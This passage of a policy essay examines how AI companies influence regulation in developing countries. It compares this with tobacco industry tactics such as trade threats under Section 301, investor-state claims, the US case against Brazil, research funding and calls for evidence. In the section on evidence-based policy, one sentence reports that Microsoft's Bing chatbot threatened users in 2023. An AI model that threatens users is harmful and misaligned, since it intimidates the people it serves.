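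Partnerships also give African governments things they need. Okolo, who has warned about corporate capture, writes in *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence* that she does not oppose company or philanthropic partnerships altogether. For many countries, especially in Africa, they are the main reliable source of funding for AI research. OpenAI opened a training academy at the University of Lagos in October 2025, and many of its students might otherwise get no training. Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data centre capacity, and a strategy cannot close that gap just by changing what it calls the companies that own the rest.

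When Okolo raised corporate capture at a conference in Morocco, an employee of an American chip company answered by listing its African projects. As she points out, free computing and training don't cancel out the same industry's lobbying against safeguards, and there is little evidence so far that these programmes bring lasting economic benefits. She also warns that a company may cut its prices for the first couple of years, and that a government may then be unable to afford a system it has come to depend on. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance says that Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda will provide training for civil servants, but will also let the company shift the cost of winning new users onto someone else.

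African governments know about this dependence. In draft AI policies issued since January 2025, officials in Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt warn that depending on American technology firms puts their countries' sovereignty and security at risk. The South African officials who wrote the policy that was later withdrawn took the same view. These drafts weaken the claim that the language of development stops officials from seeing the problem. But acting on the problem is harder than describing it, and Nigeria was taking guidance from Google in the same period that it published its draft.

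Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia recently rejected American-linked agreements that would have moved their citizens' health data abroad. Other governments are leaning towards storing data in the country but processing it elsewhere. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, thinks complete independence is unrealistic, but that governments can still control sensitive data, improve their purchasing rules and hold foreign providers to account. Governments also compete to become Africa's AI hub, and Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute notes that distrust between neighbours pushes each of them to bargain with the companies alone. Some governments don't know how dependent they are on foreign providers. According to Adeola Bojuwoye of the non-profit Digital Impact Alliance, many local AI projects, including Nigeria's Awarri, have not disclosed whose infrastructure they run on.

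## How have trade threats and investment claims been used against national rules?

When Meta clashed with Nigeria's regulators, it could only threaten to withdraw its own services. A foreign company can put much more at stake if its home government threatens the host country's exports, or if an investment treaty lets the company claim damages. Tobacco companies used both routes, while technology trade groups have so far relied mainly on trade threats.

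### How a Section 301 case works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the United States to impose trade penalties on countries whose policies it judges unfair to its commerce. An American company or trade group can petition the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also open a case itself. It asks the foreign government for consultations, takes public comments and usually holds a hearing. It then decides, normally within a year, whether the policy is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens US commerce. If so, it can impose tariffs, even on goods unrelated to the policy.

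The statute gives USTR wide discretion because an "unreasonable" policy can be one that breaks no international agreement but is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". USTR also investigates, judges and sets the penalty, so no neutral body decides the case. The accused government can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the losing country can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

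Tariff threats create pressure well before any tariff takes effect. On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed a 10 per cent tariff on Brazilian aircraft, and shares in the plane maker Embraer fell about 6 per cent, according to *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets* (Vargas, 2026). Embraer may have no view on how Brazil regulates online platforms, but it now has a reason to want the dispute settled.

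### How an investor-state claim works

In an investor-state claim, a foreign company argues before an arbitration panel that a government took its property without compensation or treated it unfairly. The claim must rest on an investment treaty between that government and the company's home country, or a country where the company has a suitable subsidiary. The company first sends a notice of dispute, which usually starts several months of negotiation. It can then file the claim, often at the World Bank's arbitration centre. Each side typically picks one arbitrator, and a third presides.

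An investment arbitration panel can't strike down a law, but it can order the government to pay compensation, and the company can pursue the state's assets abroad to collect it. A state that loses can ask for annulment on narrow grounds but can't appeal on the merits.

A warning letter costs a company almost nothing, while the government has to consider years of legal fees even if it expects to win. The finance ministry may decide that a health or technology rule isn't worth the expense, and then the company never has to file a claim. Brazil has avoided this risk because it has never had a treaty in force that allows such claims. Section 301 doesn't require a treaty, so the United States can use it against any country that sells to the United States.

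### Cigarettes in Asia

In the mid-1980s Japan, Taiwan and South Korea protected their tobacco monopolies with tariffs, import limits and restrictions on the sale of foreign brands. The Reagan administration opened a Section 301 trade case against Japan in September 1985. The following July, Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, a tobacco state, wrote to Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone suggesting that American brands have 20 per cent of the Japanese market within 18 months. That autumn Japan agreed to drop its cigarette tariff. Taiwan settled in December 1986, and South Korea settled in May 1988 after the American companies' export association filed a petition. All three settled before any penalty took effect.

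The agreements went further than equal access. Taiwan's allowed American companies to advertise in magazines. South Korea's guaranteed some advertising and restricted the government's power over cigarette tax, so a trade ministry had in effect given up two of the main tools of tobacco control. South Korea had to renegotiate the agreement in 1995 to regain some freedom over both.

Thailand resisted, and after the export association petitioned in 1989, the dispute went to a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Thailand had let in almost no foreign cigarettes for more than 20 years. It argued that its import restrictions protected health and that additives might make American cigarettes more harmful. WHO gave evidence about the dangers of opening the market.

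The panel accepted in 1990 that smoking was a serious health risk. But Thailand was still selling its own cigarettes, and the panel thought the country could protect health with rules that treated all brands alike, such as warnings, ingredient disclosure and a complete ban on advertising. It thought an advertising ban could be justified even if the ban made it harder for new foreign brands to find customers. Thailand opened its market and passed strong tobacco laws in 1992. It had to give up the discriminatory rule but kept its power to regulate. Taiwan and South Korea had no neutral panel to draw that distinction for them.

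In *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia* (1996), Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai used data from ten Asian countries for 1970 to 1991 to estimate how opening markets affected smoking. They concluded that cigarette consumption per person in the four countries was nearly 10 per cent higher in 1991 than it would have been if the markets had stayed closed. This undercuts the industry's usual claim that advertising only moves smokers between brands. However, ten countries is a small sample, and incomes and trade policy were changing at the same time. Thailand's market had been open for only about a year, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether its health rules limited the damage.

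### Philip Morris against Uruguay

In February 2010 Philip Morris International (PMI) filed a claim against Uruguay through its Swiss companies and its Uruguayan subsidiary, under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. It objected to two rules. One allowed each brand to sell only a single version, because smokers might think a "gold" or "blue" pack was safer. The other required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the front and back of each pack. PMI argued that Uruguay had in effect expropriated its trademarks and treated it unfairly, and eventually sought about $22 million.

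The claim nearly led Uruguay to loosen both rules without a ruling. Officials in the new government talked publicly about doing so later in 2010, but they kept the rules after health campaigners protested and Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, offered help with the defence.

The panel rejected all of PMI's claims in July 2016. It held that a trademark lets its owner stop others from using it but gives no absolute right to use it free of regulation, and that Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect health. Uruguay had kept few written records of how it chose the single-version rule, but the panel gave weight to the FCTC and accepted that a country with limited resources could rely on the evidence gathered under that treaty. One arbitrator would have found the single-version rule arbitrary.

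Uruguay spent about $10.3 million on its defence over six years. The panel ordered PMI to pay $7 million of that, plus the panel's own costs. Even after a clear win, Uruguay and its donors had to cover more than $3 million.

Poorer countries were more easily frightened. *The New York Times* reported in December 2013 that Namibia had passed a tobacco law in 2010, received a stream of industry warnings that the law violated trade treaties, and three years later had not put any of its main provisions into effect. PMI warned Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, that plain packaging could bring a huge amount of trade litigation. Such warnings don't prove why a government delayed, since an understaffed ministry may be slow anyway. New Zealand provides clearer evidence of regulatory chill, because its government said in 2013 that it would hold back its plain packaging law until the legal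 challenges to Australia's were resolved. Australia defeated PMI's investment claim in 2015 because the company had moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong to use a treaty.

In March 2015 Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation set up a $4 million fund to help low- and middle-income countries with tobacco trade and investment disputes. The fund also paid for help drafting laws that would be harder to challenge. Uruguay spent more than twice that amount on one case, so the fund could not have paid for full arbitrations in several countries. It was probably more useful at the warning letter stage, when a small ministry needs a specialist to tell it whether the threat is serious.

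Technology companies have used the same kind of warning. In December 2019, a Colombian regulator ordered the ride-hailing company Uber to stop operating. Uber then told the government that the order violated the US–Colombia trade agreement, which allows investor claims. No company is publicly known to have brought such a claim over an AI law, but the companies now building data centres across the developing world could try, since data centres are the sort of large, fixed investment these treaties protect.

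### The investigation of Brazil

In October 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, sent the US government a list of Brazilian policies it objected to. According to Viana (2025), in *Trump's move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech's interests*, CCIA complained that Brazil's AI bill put "excessive reporting obligations" on high-risk and low-risk products without defining either properly, and that developers would have to pay for any Brazilian content used to train their models. It asked the US government to monitor the AI bill and guard against discriminatory treatment, but to urge Brazil to reject a separate bill that would have required Brazilians to hold 25 per cent of the voting shares in technology companies.

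In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods. According to The Star's *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* (2026), 40 points of it were punishment for Brazil's prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro. Trump also ordered a Section 301 investigation, which USTR (2025) opened on 15 July. It covered digital trade and electronic payments, but also ethanol, preferential tariffs, corruption, intellectual property and illegal deforestation. CCIA (2025) welcomed the investigation, saying it looked forward to "relief for industry operations in Brazil".

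Viana links the investigation to CCIA's list. CCIA's documented requests may well explain why the investigation covered digital trade, but not why it covered ethanol or deforestation. Trump also openly stated a political motive.

Other trade groups used the comment period to attack the AI bill. In its *Written Submission of the National Foreign Trade Council* (2025), NFTC objected that the bill covered everyday business functions and failed to separate the developer of a high-risk system from the organisation that uses it, and that its copyright rules amounted to a tax on foreign developers. NFTC also warned that a 50 per cent tariff would hurt American businesses and invite retaliation. It wanted Brazil to change its policies in exchange for tariff relief, which lets companies benefit from the threat while avoiding the cost of a lasting trade war.

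In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the 50 per cent tariff, which was based on a different law, and this made Section 301 more important to the administration. By late November it had proposed Section 301 tariffs of 15 to 40 per cent on 14 economies, 12 of them in Asia, as Williams (2026) reports in *US Section 301 Tariffs on Asia Explained, Up to 35%*.

USTR ruled against Brazil on 1 June 2026 and announced a 25 per cent tariff on 15 July, after receiving more than 360 written comments and hearing 77 witnesses (USTR, 2026). The tariff took effect a week later (EY, *USTR issues Notice of Action imposing 25% Section 301 tariffs*, 2026). It exempted beef, orange juice, aircraft and energy, among other goods.

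USTR did not include the AI bill among the practices listed in its fact sheet. Its digital complaints concerned Pix, the payment system run by Brazil's central bank, and secret court orders that required American platforms to remove political content and suspend accounts or face heavy fines. But USTR did not clear the rest of Brazil's digital policy. Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) quotes USTR as declining "at this time" to make findings on the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platform liability or on limits to data transfers. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026), filed on 1 July, lists "burdensome AI regulation" among several issues that the decision had not addressed and that CCIA wanted USTR to keep pursuing.

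Twenty members of the US House of Representatives then asked USTR, in a letter dated 23 July, to include the digital markets bill in any trade talks with Brazil (Office of Rep. Adrian Smith, 2026). Neither house of Brazil's Congress had passed the bill. The Brazilian rapporteur published his narrower version the same month. Brazilian businesses had also wanted the changes, so the timing doesn't show that the tariff caused them.

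On 25 November USTR proposed the aircraft tariff and higher duties on sugar sold above Brazil's import quota. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said the aim was "to help bring Brazil to the table" (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). Brazil replied that the real aim was to make it change its rules on Pix, digital commerce and preferential trade, and that it would not yield. It also complained that Washington had promised in August to send terms for a possible trade agreement and never had (Xinhua, *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs*, 2026). The sugar duty would be $0.44 to $0.60 per kilogram, with comments due by 30 December (The Rio Times, *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar*, 2026). USTR will hold a hearing on 14 January 2027.

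Brazil's lower house still passed the digital markets bill eight days after the proposal. The Senate will consider it as that hearing approaches. Nobody has published evidence that the tariff dispute delayed the AI bill, which had already stalled for other reasons. But senators and deputies know that American trade groups have asked Washington to watch the AI bill.

### Digital clauses in the new trade agreements

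Brazil can resist US trade pressure partly because the United States buys only about an eighth of its exports. Cambodia sends more than a third of its exports there, and it has signed an "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade" that limits its future digital laws. Nine other partners have such agreements: Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares the agreements' clauses, several of which would matter to someone drafting an AI law.

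| Clause | Where it appears | What a regulator could no longer safely do |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain from "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" | All ten in some form; Bangladesh's covers only digital products | Exempt local AI companies from a test that similar American companies must pass |
| "Address existing services trade barriers" | Argentina, Ecuador, Indonesia, Jordan | Assume that older rules are exempt |
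| No digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce" | Cambodia | Copy Brazil's digital markets bill without risking a dispute |
| Ensure "the free transfer of data across trusted borders" | Jordan | Require developers to keep business data in the country as a general rule |
| Take comments from "interested persons, domestic and foreign" | Argentina, Bangladesh and Cambodia, among others | Limit a consultation on a draft regulation to national groups |

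The duty to consult may help a ministry. The government must publish proposed regulations and explain their purpose, which creates a record that makes later interference easier to detect. The duty gives foreign companies a right to comment but no right to private meetings, so rules like Kenya's on contact with the tobacco industry could probably coexist with it. But the duty could also make information capture easier.

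CCIA calls these agreements binding, but Malaysia's digital minister told parliament in November 2025 that his country's agreement was non-binding and did not compromise its sovereignty, according to The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025). The text published by MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, uses obligatory wording such as "Malaysia shall apply". Malaysia also agreed to drop a contribution requirement for American social media and cloud providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*. A footnote to the digital clause gives the minister's position some support by confirming Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. Each of the ten agreements takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures, so a signature alone doesn't bind a country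 to all of its terms.

None of the enforcement clauses that CCIA reproduces sends a dispute to a neutral panel. A party that thinks the other has broken the agreement should seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law, which for the United States could mean Section 301. Bangladesh accepted a more one-sided clause that lets the United States restore the tariff rate it set for Bangladesh in April 2025. The Supreme Court has since ruled against the legal basis of those tariffs, so the United States may no longer be able to use this penalty, but the agreement also leaves it free to impose other tariffs.

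### Source code

Trade negotiators have also tried to stop regulators from demanding source code, the program text that engineers write. ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents app developers, argued in the Brazil case that handing it over creates "an untenable risk of theft and piracy". This is a fair concern, because a regulator that collected the code of every bank's fraud detection system and had poor security would be an obvious target for thieves.

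The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from requiring access to source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, selling or using software. A Mexican regulator therefore can't make every developer of a loan-scoring system submit its code before the system goes on sale. The regulator can still demand the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if it protects the code from disclosure.

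This exception is narrower than it seems, because a regulator may not know there is something to investigate until it has examined the system. But the code is often not what the regulator needs. How an AI model treats loan applicants depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a regulator can run its own test cases without seeing the code or the weights. It is unsettled whether "algorithm" in such a clause covers weights. A government negotiating such a clause today should ask for an explicit exception for testing, documentation and access to weights.

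In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for proposed WTO rules on source code, saying it needed room to decide its own technology policy. A developing country could make the same argument, although the current US administration again treats national source code rules as trade barriers.

### The annual list of trade barriers

USTR publishes an annual report on foreign trade barriers, drawing on submissions from companies and trade groups. An entry has no legal effect, but a government can see from it what American negotiators are likely to raise. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026) summarises the 2026 edition for Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes much of the USTR report. That edition lists the European Union's AI Act and AI policies in five other jurisdictions. Most of those five entries concern efforts to build a local AI industry, such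 as subsidies in Japan and procurement rules in South Korea and Ecuador, rather than safety rules.

That could change as more countries pass AI laws. The report already covers data transfer rules in 34 jurisdictions, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and Vietnam, up from 27 the year before. It also lists proposed digital competition laws in Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam. In a January 2026 filing, CCIA (2026) urged USTR to see South Korea's computing thresholds for AI and India's proposed copyright levies as part of "a systemic effort to target U.S. technology leadership".

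### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

Trade officials and industry groups argue that a law can target American companies without naming them. The National Foreign Trade Council pointed out that Brazil expected its digital competition rules to cover no more than ten companies, and that five of the first six companies designated under a similar European law were American. If a government sets a threshold just above the size of its own largest company, larger foreign companies carry the whole burden, while local companies and smaller Chinese rivals escape.

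Brazil answered that its laws apply equally to domestic and foreign companies, and that the United States can't treat a rule as discriminatory just because the most visible companies in a sector are American. One test is whether a local company of the same size, doing the same thing, would face the same duty, and whether the threshold can be justified by something other than which companies it covers. A rule that designates companies by market power would pass if the regulator could explain the threshold. The sixth company on the European list was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

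By that test, the bill that reserved 25 per cent of voting shares for Brazilians was plainly discriminatory, and CCIA was right to object. USTR also has a reasonable complaint that South Korea excluded American companies from procurement programmes for AI infrastructure. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), USTR cited limits on who could bid for advanced chips. The case against Pix is less clear. Brazil's central bank has a conflict of interest because it regulates a market in which it also competes, but this affects Brazilian payment companies too, and Brazil says Google Pay was the system's largest payment initiator.

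Most complaints about Brazil's AI bill do not concern discrimination against foreign companies. A vague definition of high risk, for example, would trouble a start-up in São Paulo as much as one in California. The copyright duty is a harder case. It would apply to every developer, but it would cost American companies the most because they train most of the large models used in Brazil. Public Citizen and Data Privacy Brasil Research's *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR-2025-0043* (2025) disputed the claim that Brazil's practices were unfair.

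A government can show that its rules treat foreign and domestic companies alike and still face US tariffs under Section 301. In its final ruling on Brazil, USTR called the country's practices "unreasonable", a finding that does not require discrimination. In the Thai cigarette case, a neutral panel made the United States accept health rules that treated domestic and imported cigarettes alike. Governments facing Section 301 tariffs have no such protection unless the WTO can enforce its rulings again.

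### What to check before signing or legislating

The ministry drafting the AI law should read a trade agreement before the trade ministry signs it. Its lawyers can check whether any clause would forbid the law's planned duties, such as bias tests or rules on where health data must be stored. They should also check who decides whether the country has broken the agreement. If a stronger trading partner decides alone, it can interpret a vague phrase such as "unjustifiably restricts" however it wants.

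Nine of the ten recent agreements state that they do not prevent further tariffs over unfair trade practices, import surges or national security. A government could give up its power to pass a digital competition law and still face a new tariff the next year. A concession on AI rules might still be worth making for a garment industry that employs hundreds of thousands of people, but officials weighing such a concession should not count on lasting protection from tariffs.

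Governments can obtain exceptions most easily before they sign a treaty. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2016, let governments exclude tobacco control measures from investor-state claims, and its successor kept the provision. A similar exclusion for AI safety and anti-discrimination rules would remove the threat of arbitration over them, but it would not prevent US trade action under Section 301.

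Before passing an AI law, the government should list the investment treaties already in force, including those with countries where foreign developers have subsidiaries. PMI, an American company, sued Uruguay under a Swiss treaty. Cancelling an old treaty may not help quickly, because many protect existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends. The government should also check its contracts for promises not to change the law. A data centre agreement that freezes the law for 20 years could give a company a claim over any later AI rule. Uruguay had never promised PMI that its packaging rules would stay the same, which helped its defence.

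The draft should set out the harm it addresses, the evidence, the alternatives officials considered and the reason for each threshold. Uruguay could rely on the FCTC to fill gaps in its records, but no AI treaty offers comparable support, so a ministry will need complete records of its own. Officials should also identify the exporters that American tariffs would hurt and talk to them early. Otherwise they may first hear about the AI law from a trade group that wants to stop it.

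## How far does the tobacco comparison hold for AI?

American trade groups asked their government to put pressure on Thailand over cigarettes and, a generation later, on Brazil over digital rules. A government can't work out how to respond from that resemblance, because Article 5.3 is based on what tobacco companies sell and would apply even if they had always behaved well. A company could also use every method in BAT's files to defend a useful product. So a ministry writing an AI law needs to know whether AI companies behave like tobacco companies and, separately, whether it would be right to keep them out of rulemaking in the same way.

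### The companies' methods

Birhane and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. Seven experts compiled the list over ten months of weekly meetings, drawing on news reports about AI regulation and research on capture, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. It is easy to find a tobacco case for each category.

| Category | Examples of mechanisms | A tobacco case |
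|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations, economic threats to governments | BAT's warnings about its investment in Uzbekistan |
| Conflicting involvement | Revolving door, officials who own shares in regulated companies | The former Philip Morris manager who became a minister in New Zealand |
| Market influence | Setting industry standards, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy | The growers' association that signed the companies' objections in Kenya |
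| Elusion of law | Ignoring or misreading existing law, moving work to countries with weak rules, bribery | Bangladeshi packs with warnings on the wrong half |
| Influence over knowledge and debate | Funding research, publicity campaigns, playing down risks | The "independent" studies of Project Hauser |

The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because research on tobacco helped shape the list. The team's search of 100 news articles is a better test. They drew 25 at random from a collection shared among researchers. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

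The 249 instances came from all but 11 of the articles. Apart from influence over knowledge and debate, the most common category was elusion of law, mostly companies ignoring competition, privacy, copyright and labour laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. In 49 articles, someone also offered a justification. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and "red tape" in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. Tobacco companies made similar claims about jobs and investment, but AI companies can also plausibly warn that a country will fall behind its rivals without their products, which cigarette makers could not. A finance minister will find that warning harder to dismiss.

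The counts provide no direct evidence about developing states, because the searches covered only the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. The lack of any overlap in about a third of the articles suggests that the labels depend heavily on the reader, although exact agreement is hard to reach when there are 27 labels and an article may need several.

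The results also depended on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of those from the researchers' own collection and 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books may be breaking the law without trying to change it, so part of the total is not industry interference in the sense used here. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any mechanism caused any rule to change. Their work supports the modest conclusion that AI companies use many of the same kinds of methods as tobacco companies.

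### Money for research

By 1986, the tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research had awarded more than $130 million in grants, which had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was sound, but lawyers usually chose the projects and turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. At a trial in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities the council supported.

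Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked for a parallel with tobacco in technology companies' funding of computer scientists. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 academics at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could determine the funding of 149, and 77 of these (52 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Depending on the funding of the other 118, the share for the whole group lies between 29 and 73 per cent.

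Of the 33 academics who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 had received money from large technology companies. Counting student funding and past jobs, the figure rose to 32. The study did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded academics, and an internship ten years ago is weak evidence of bias today. It also covered only four rich universities, so its results may not hold for a department in Accra or Dhaka. Still, a prominent professor invited to advise a ministry on AI is likely to have taken money from a company the law would regulate, so the ministry should ask about funding.

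Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove the companies intend to influence academics. Litigation revealed the tobacco companies' intent by opening their files, but nobody has opened a comparable archive for AI. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money changes research whatever the intent, because academics learn which questions attract grants. The closest thing they found to the tobacco lawyers' veto was a set of leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". This interfered with research, but it was much milder than refusing to fund anyone who accepts that a product kills.

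AI developers have also published warnings about their own products, whereas tobacco companies hid their research findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives examples. In 2025 Google reported that one of its models had crossed an internal warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic reported adding safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

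Such statements deserve some credit, but not complete trust. In 1954 the tobacco companies declared in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers that they accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility". Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as a warning about secrecy, but they are careful not to assume that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. They think it remains to be seen whether the companies will live up to their public commitments.

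### When a request for evidence causes delay

S. J. Green, once BAT's head of research, came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him in making a similar argument about AI. The paper objects to a standard of proof so high that nobody can meet it before the harm is done, not to the use of evidence itself. It also argues that the available evidence tends to favour the companies. Developers choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them work for the companies or receive funding from them.

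The most useful part of the argument is its distinction between substantive and process rules. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with a system, such as a ban on using it in hiring. A process rule governs how the developer works, such as a requirement to register a model, assess its risks or report serious incidents. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone the hiring ban, but it is a reason to introduce the reporting requirement sooner, because the reports would provide evidence.

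Companies might object that reporting is a burden and that governments will use the information to justify stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do some of these things, and that if disclosure does lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. The first answer is weaker for a small firm in Nairobi, which has made no such promises, but a ministry can exempt small firms from most of the duties.

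One target of their criticism was a 2024 article led by Bommasani, which argued that highly committal policies should require strong evidence. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had business ties that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the omission does not make its argument wrong. Bommasani and colleagues note in the later California study that acting early on thin evidence can produce useless or unnecessary rules. But they also count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and they favour disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. In practice, both camps would have a government start with much the same measures.

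The tobacco record shows that a request for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular request is one. Officials can ask what evidence the company making the request has supplied, and whether it supports a rule that would produce more. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society, trade groups and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The paper suggests that the industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a way to delay. A company could also have good unpublished evidence from its own tests, which the ministry should ask to see.

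### Why Article 5.3 keeps the companies out

A cigarette harms people when they use it as the maker intends, and no rules can satisfy both the company and the health ministry. Officials therefore know in advance how the company's advice on tobacco policy will be biased. They also lose little by doing without it, since they can learn what smoking does from hospitals and surveys.

Most AI products do not fit this description, as Abdalla and Abdalla concede. They write that people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the damage a recommendation algorithm does is much harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays wants accurate readings, and so does a developer that hopes to sell to other hospitals. They may still fight, sometimes bitterly, over who pays for testing and who is liable for a missed tumour, but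 a good rule can settle these conflicts and leave both sides better off. Bommasani and colleagues give seat belts and building codes as examples of rules that supported both innovation and public trust.

The tobacco comparison does fit a few AI products. An app designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent causes harm when it works as intended, and its maker has nothing useful to tell the officials drafting a ban. The premise of irreconcilable conflict can therefore be true of a particular product, even though it is not true of the AI industry as a whole.

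### Other ways in which AI differs

Officials depend on AI developers for technical knowledge more than health ministries depended on cigarette makers. But officials can need a company's information without needing its opinion on the rule, and a law can compel the company to provide that information. The Article 5.3 Guidelines similarly call for regular reports from tobacco companies.

Compulsory reports will not capture all the knowledge regulators need. Dickinson points out that much of it concerns how people use a system and what trade-offs engineers make when they adjust it, and that this knowledge is hard to transfer from a firm to the state. Officials therefore sometimes have to ask engineers follow-up questions.

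The state buys AI as well as regulating it, so many officials in tax offices, hospitals and police forces must talk to suppliers every week. A rule that allowed contact only when strictly necessary would either stop this work or allow so much contact that the limit meant little. Buying AI also gives the state its own interest in weak rules. A ministry that uses an algorithm to detect welfare fraud may not want a law that lets claimants challenge its decisions. Governments that own cigarette companies have a similar conflict of interest, and the tobacco safeguards worked worst in those countries.

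AI companies also disagree with one another more than tobacco companies did about health law. BAT tried to turn a tax against Philip Morris, but neither company wanted people to smoke less. Anthropic asked visiting Brazilian deputies for compulsory safety testing, while many other AI companies wanted lighter rules. A ministry can use these disagreements, because a company may point out a flaw in a rival's proposed clause that the rival didn't mention. It should expect less help where the companies' interests coincide, as they often do on payment for training data.

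Many AI rules mainly bind domestic organisations. A law requiring lenders to explain why software rejected an applicant, for example, most directly affects local banks. The Philippine circular could define the tobacco industry broadly and still leave out most of the economy, but a similarly broad definition of the AI industry would cover banks, hospitals, universities and much of the government. Any exclusion would have to apply to a narrower group, such as the large developers and cloud suppliers.

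### Three answers

Some writers want a firewall against the AI industry like the one used against tobacco companies. Birhane and colleagues cite a tobacco researcher, Lee, who calls for separation between public and private interests, binding rules on contact between government and industry, and protection for academic research. The case for applying this to AI is strongest in a small ministry, because officials there can't check every claim a company makes, and even honest officials tend to adopt the views of people they see often. Disclosure would tell the public about the problem without removing it, which is why Abdalla and Abdalla prefer "sequestration", in which a profession cuts or severely limits its ties with the industry. A firm rule also takes less work to enforce, because nobody has to prove that a particular meeting did harm.

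A firewall between companies and officials would do more harm in AI regulation than in tobacco regulation, because some of what AI companies know would improve the law. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge a similar problem in academia, where critical research on AI is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they treat as trade secrets. They want laws that force companies to give independent academics access. Until a country has such a law, a complete firewall would leave its officials knowing less than the companies, with no way to learn more.

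According to Birhane and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommends that governments engage a diverse range of interests, give the public access to information, submit decisions to outside control, and adopt codes of conduct. On this view, a company is one interested party among several, and its errors are easier to catch when others can read and answer its submission. Officials also get the technical detail they need without having to treat it as neutral.

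The American comments that Tran and colleagues studied offer some support for the comparison. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 of the 2,664 comments, but did not dominate, and Tran and colleagues found little sign that written comments alone lead to information capture. That finding is limited because they counted trade groups separately from businesses, compared citation counts holding comment length equal, and did not measure whether comments changed any rule. Earlier research they cite found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues also found that trade groups cited laws more than three times as often as businesses did, so the industry may make its best legal arguments through trade groups.

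Open participation depends on having people outside the industry who can respond. In a country with few AI specialists and no consumer groups with paid staff, even a well-run consultation may receive forty letters from companies and one from a university. Birhane and colleagues add that safeguards are hard to introduce once capture is well advanced, because the officials who would adopt them are already under the industry's influence. The researchers think public campaigns may then be needed to create pressure for change.

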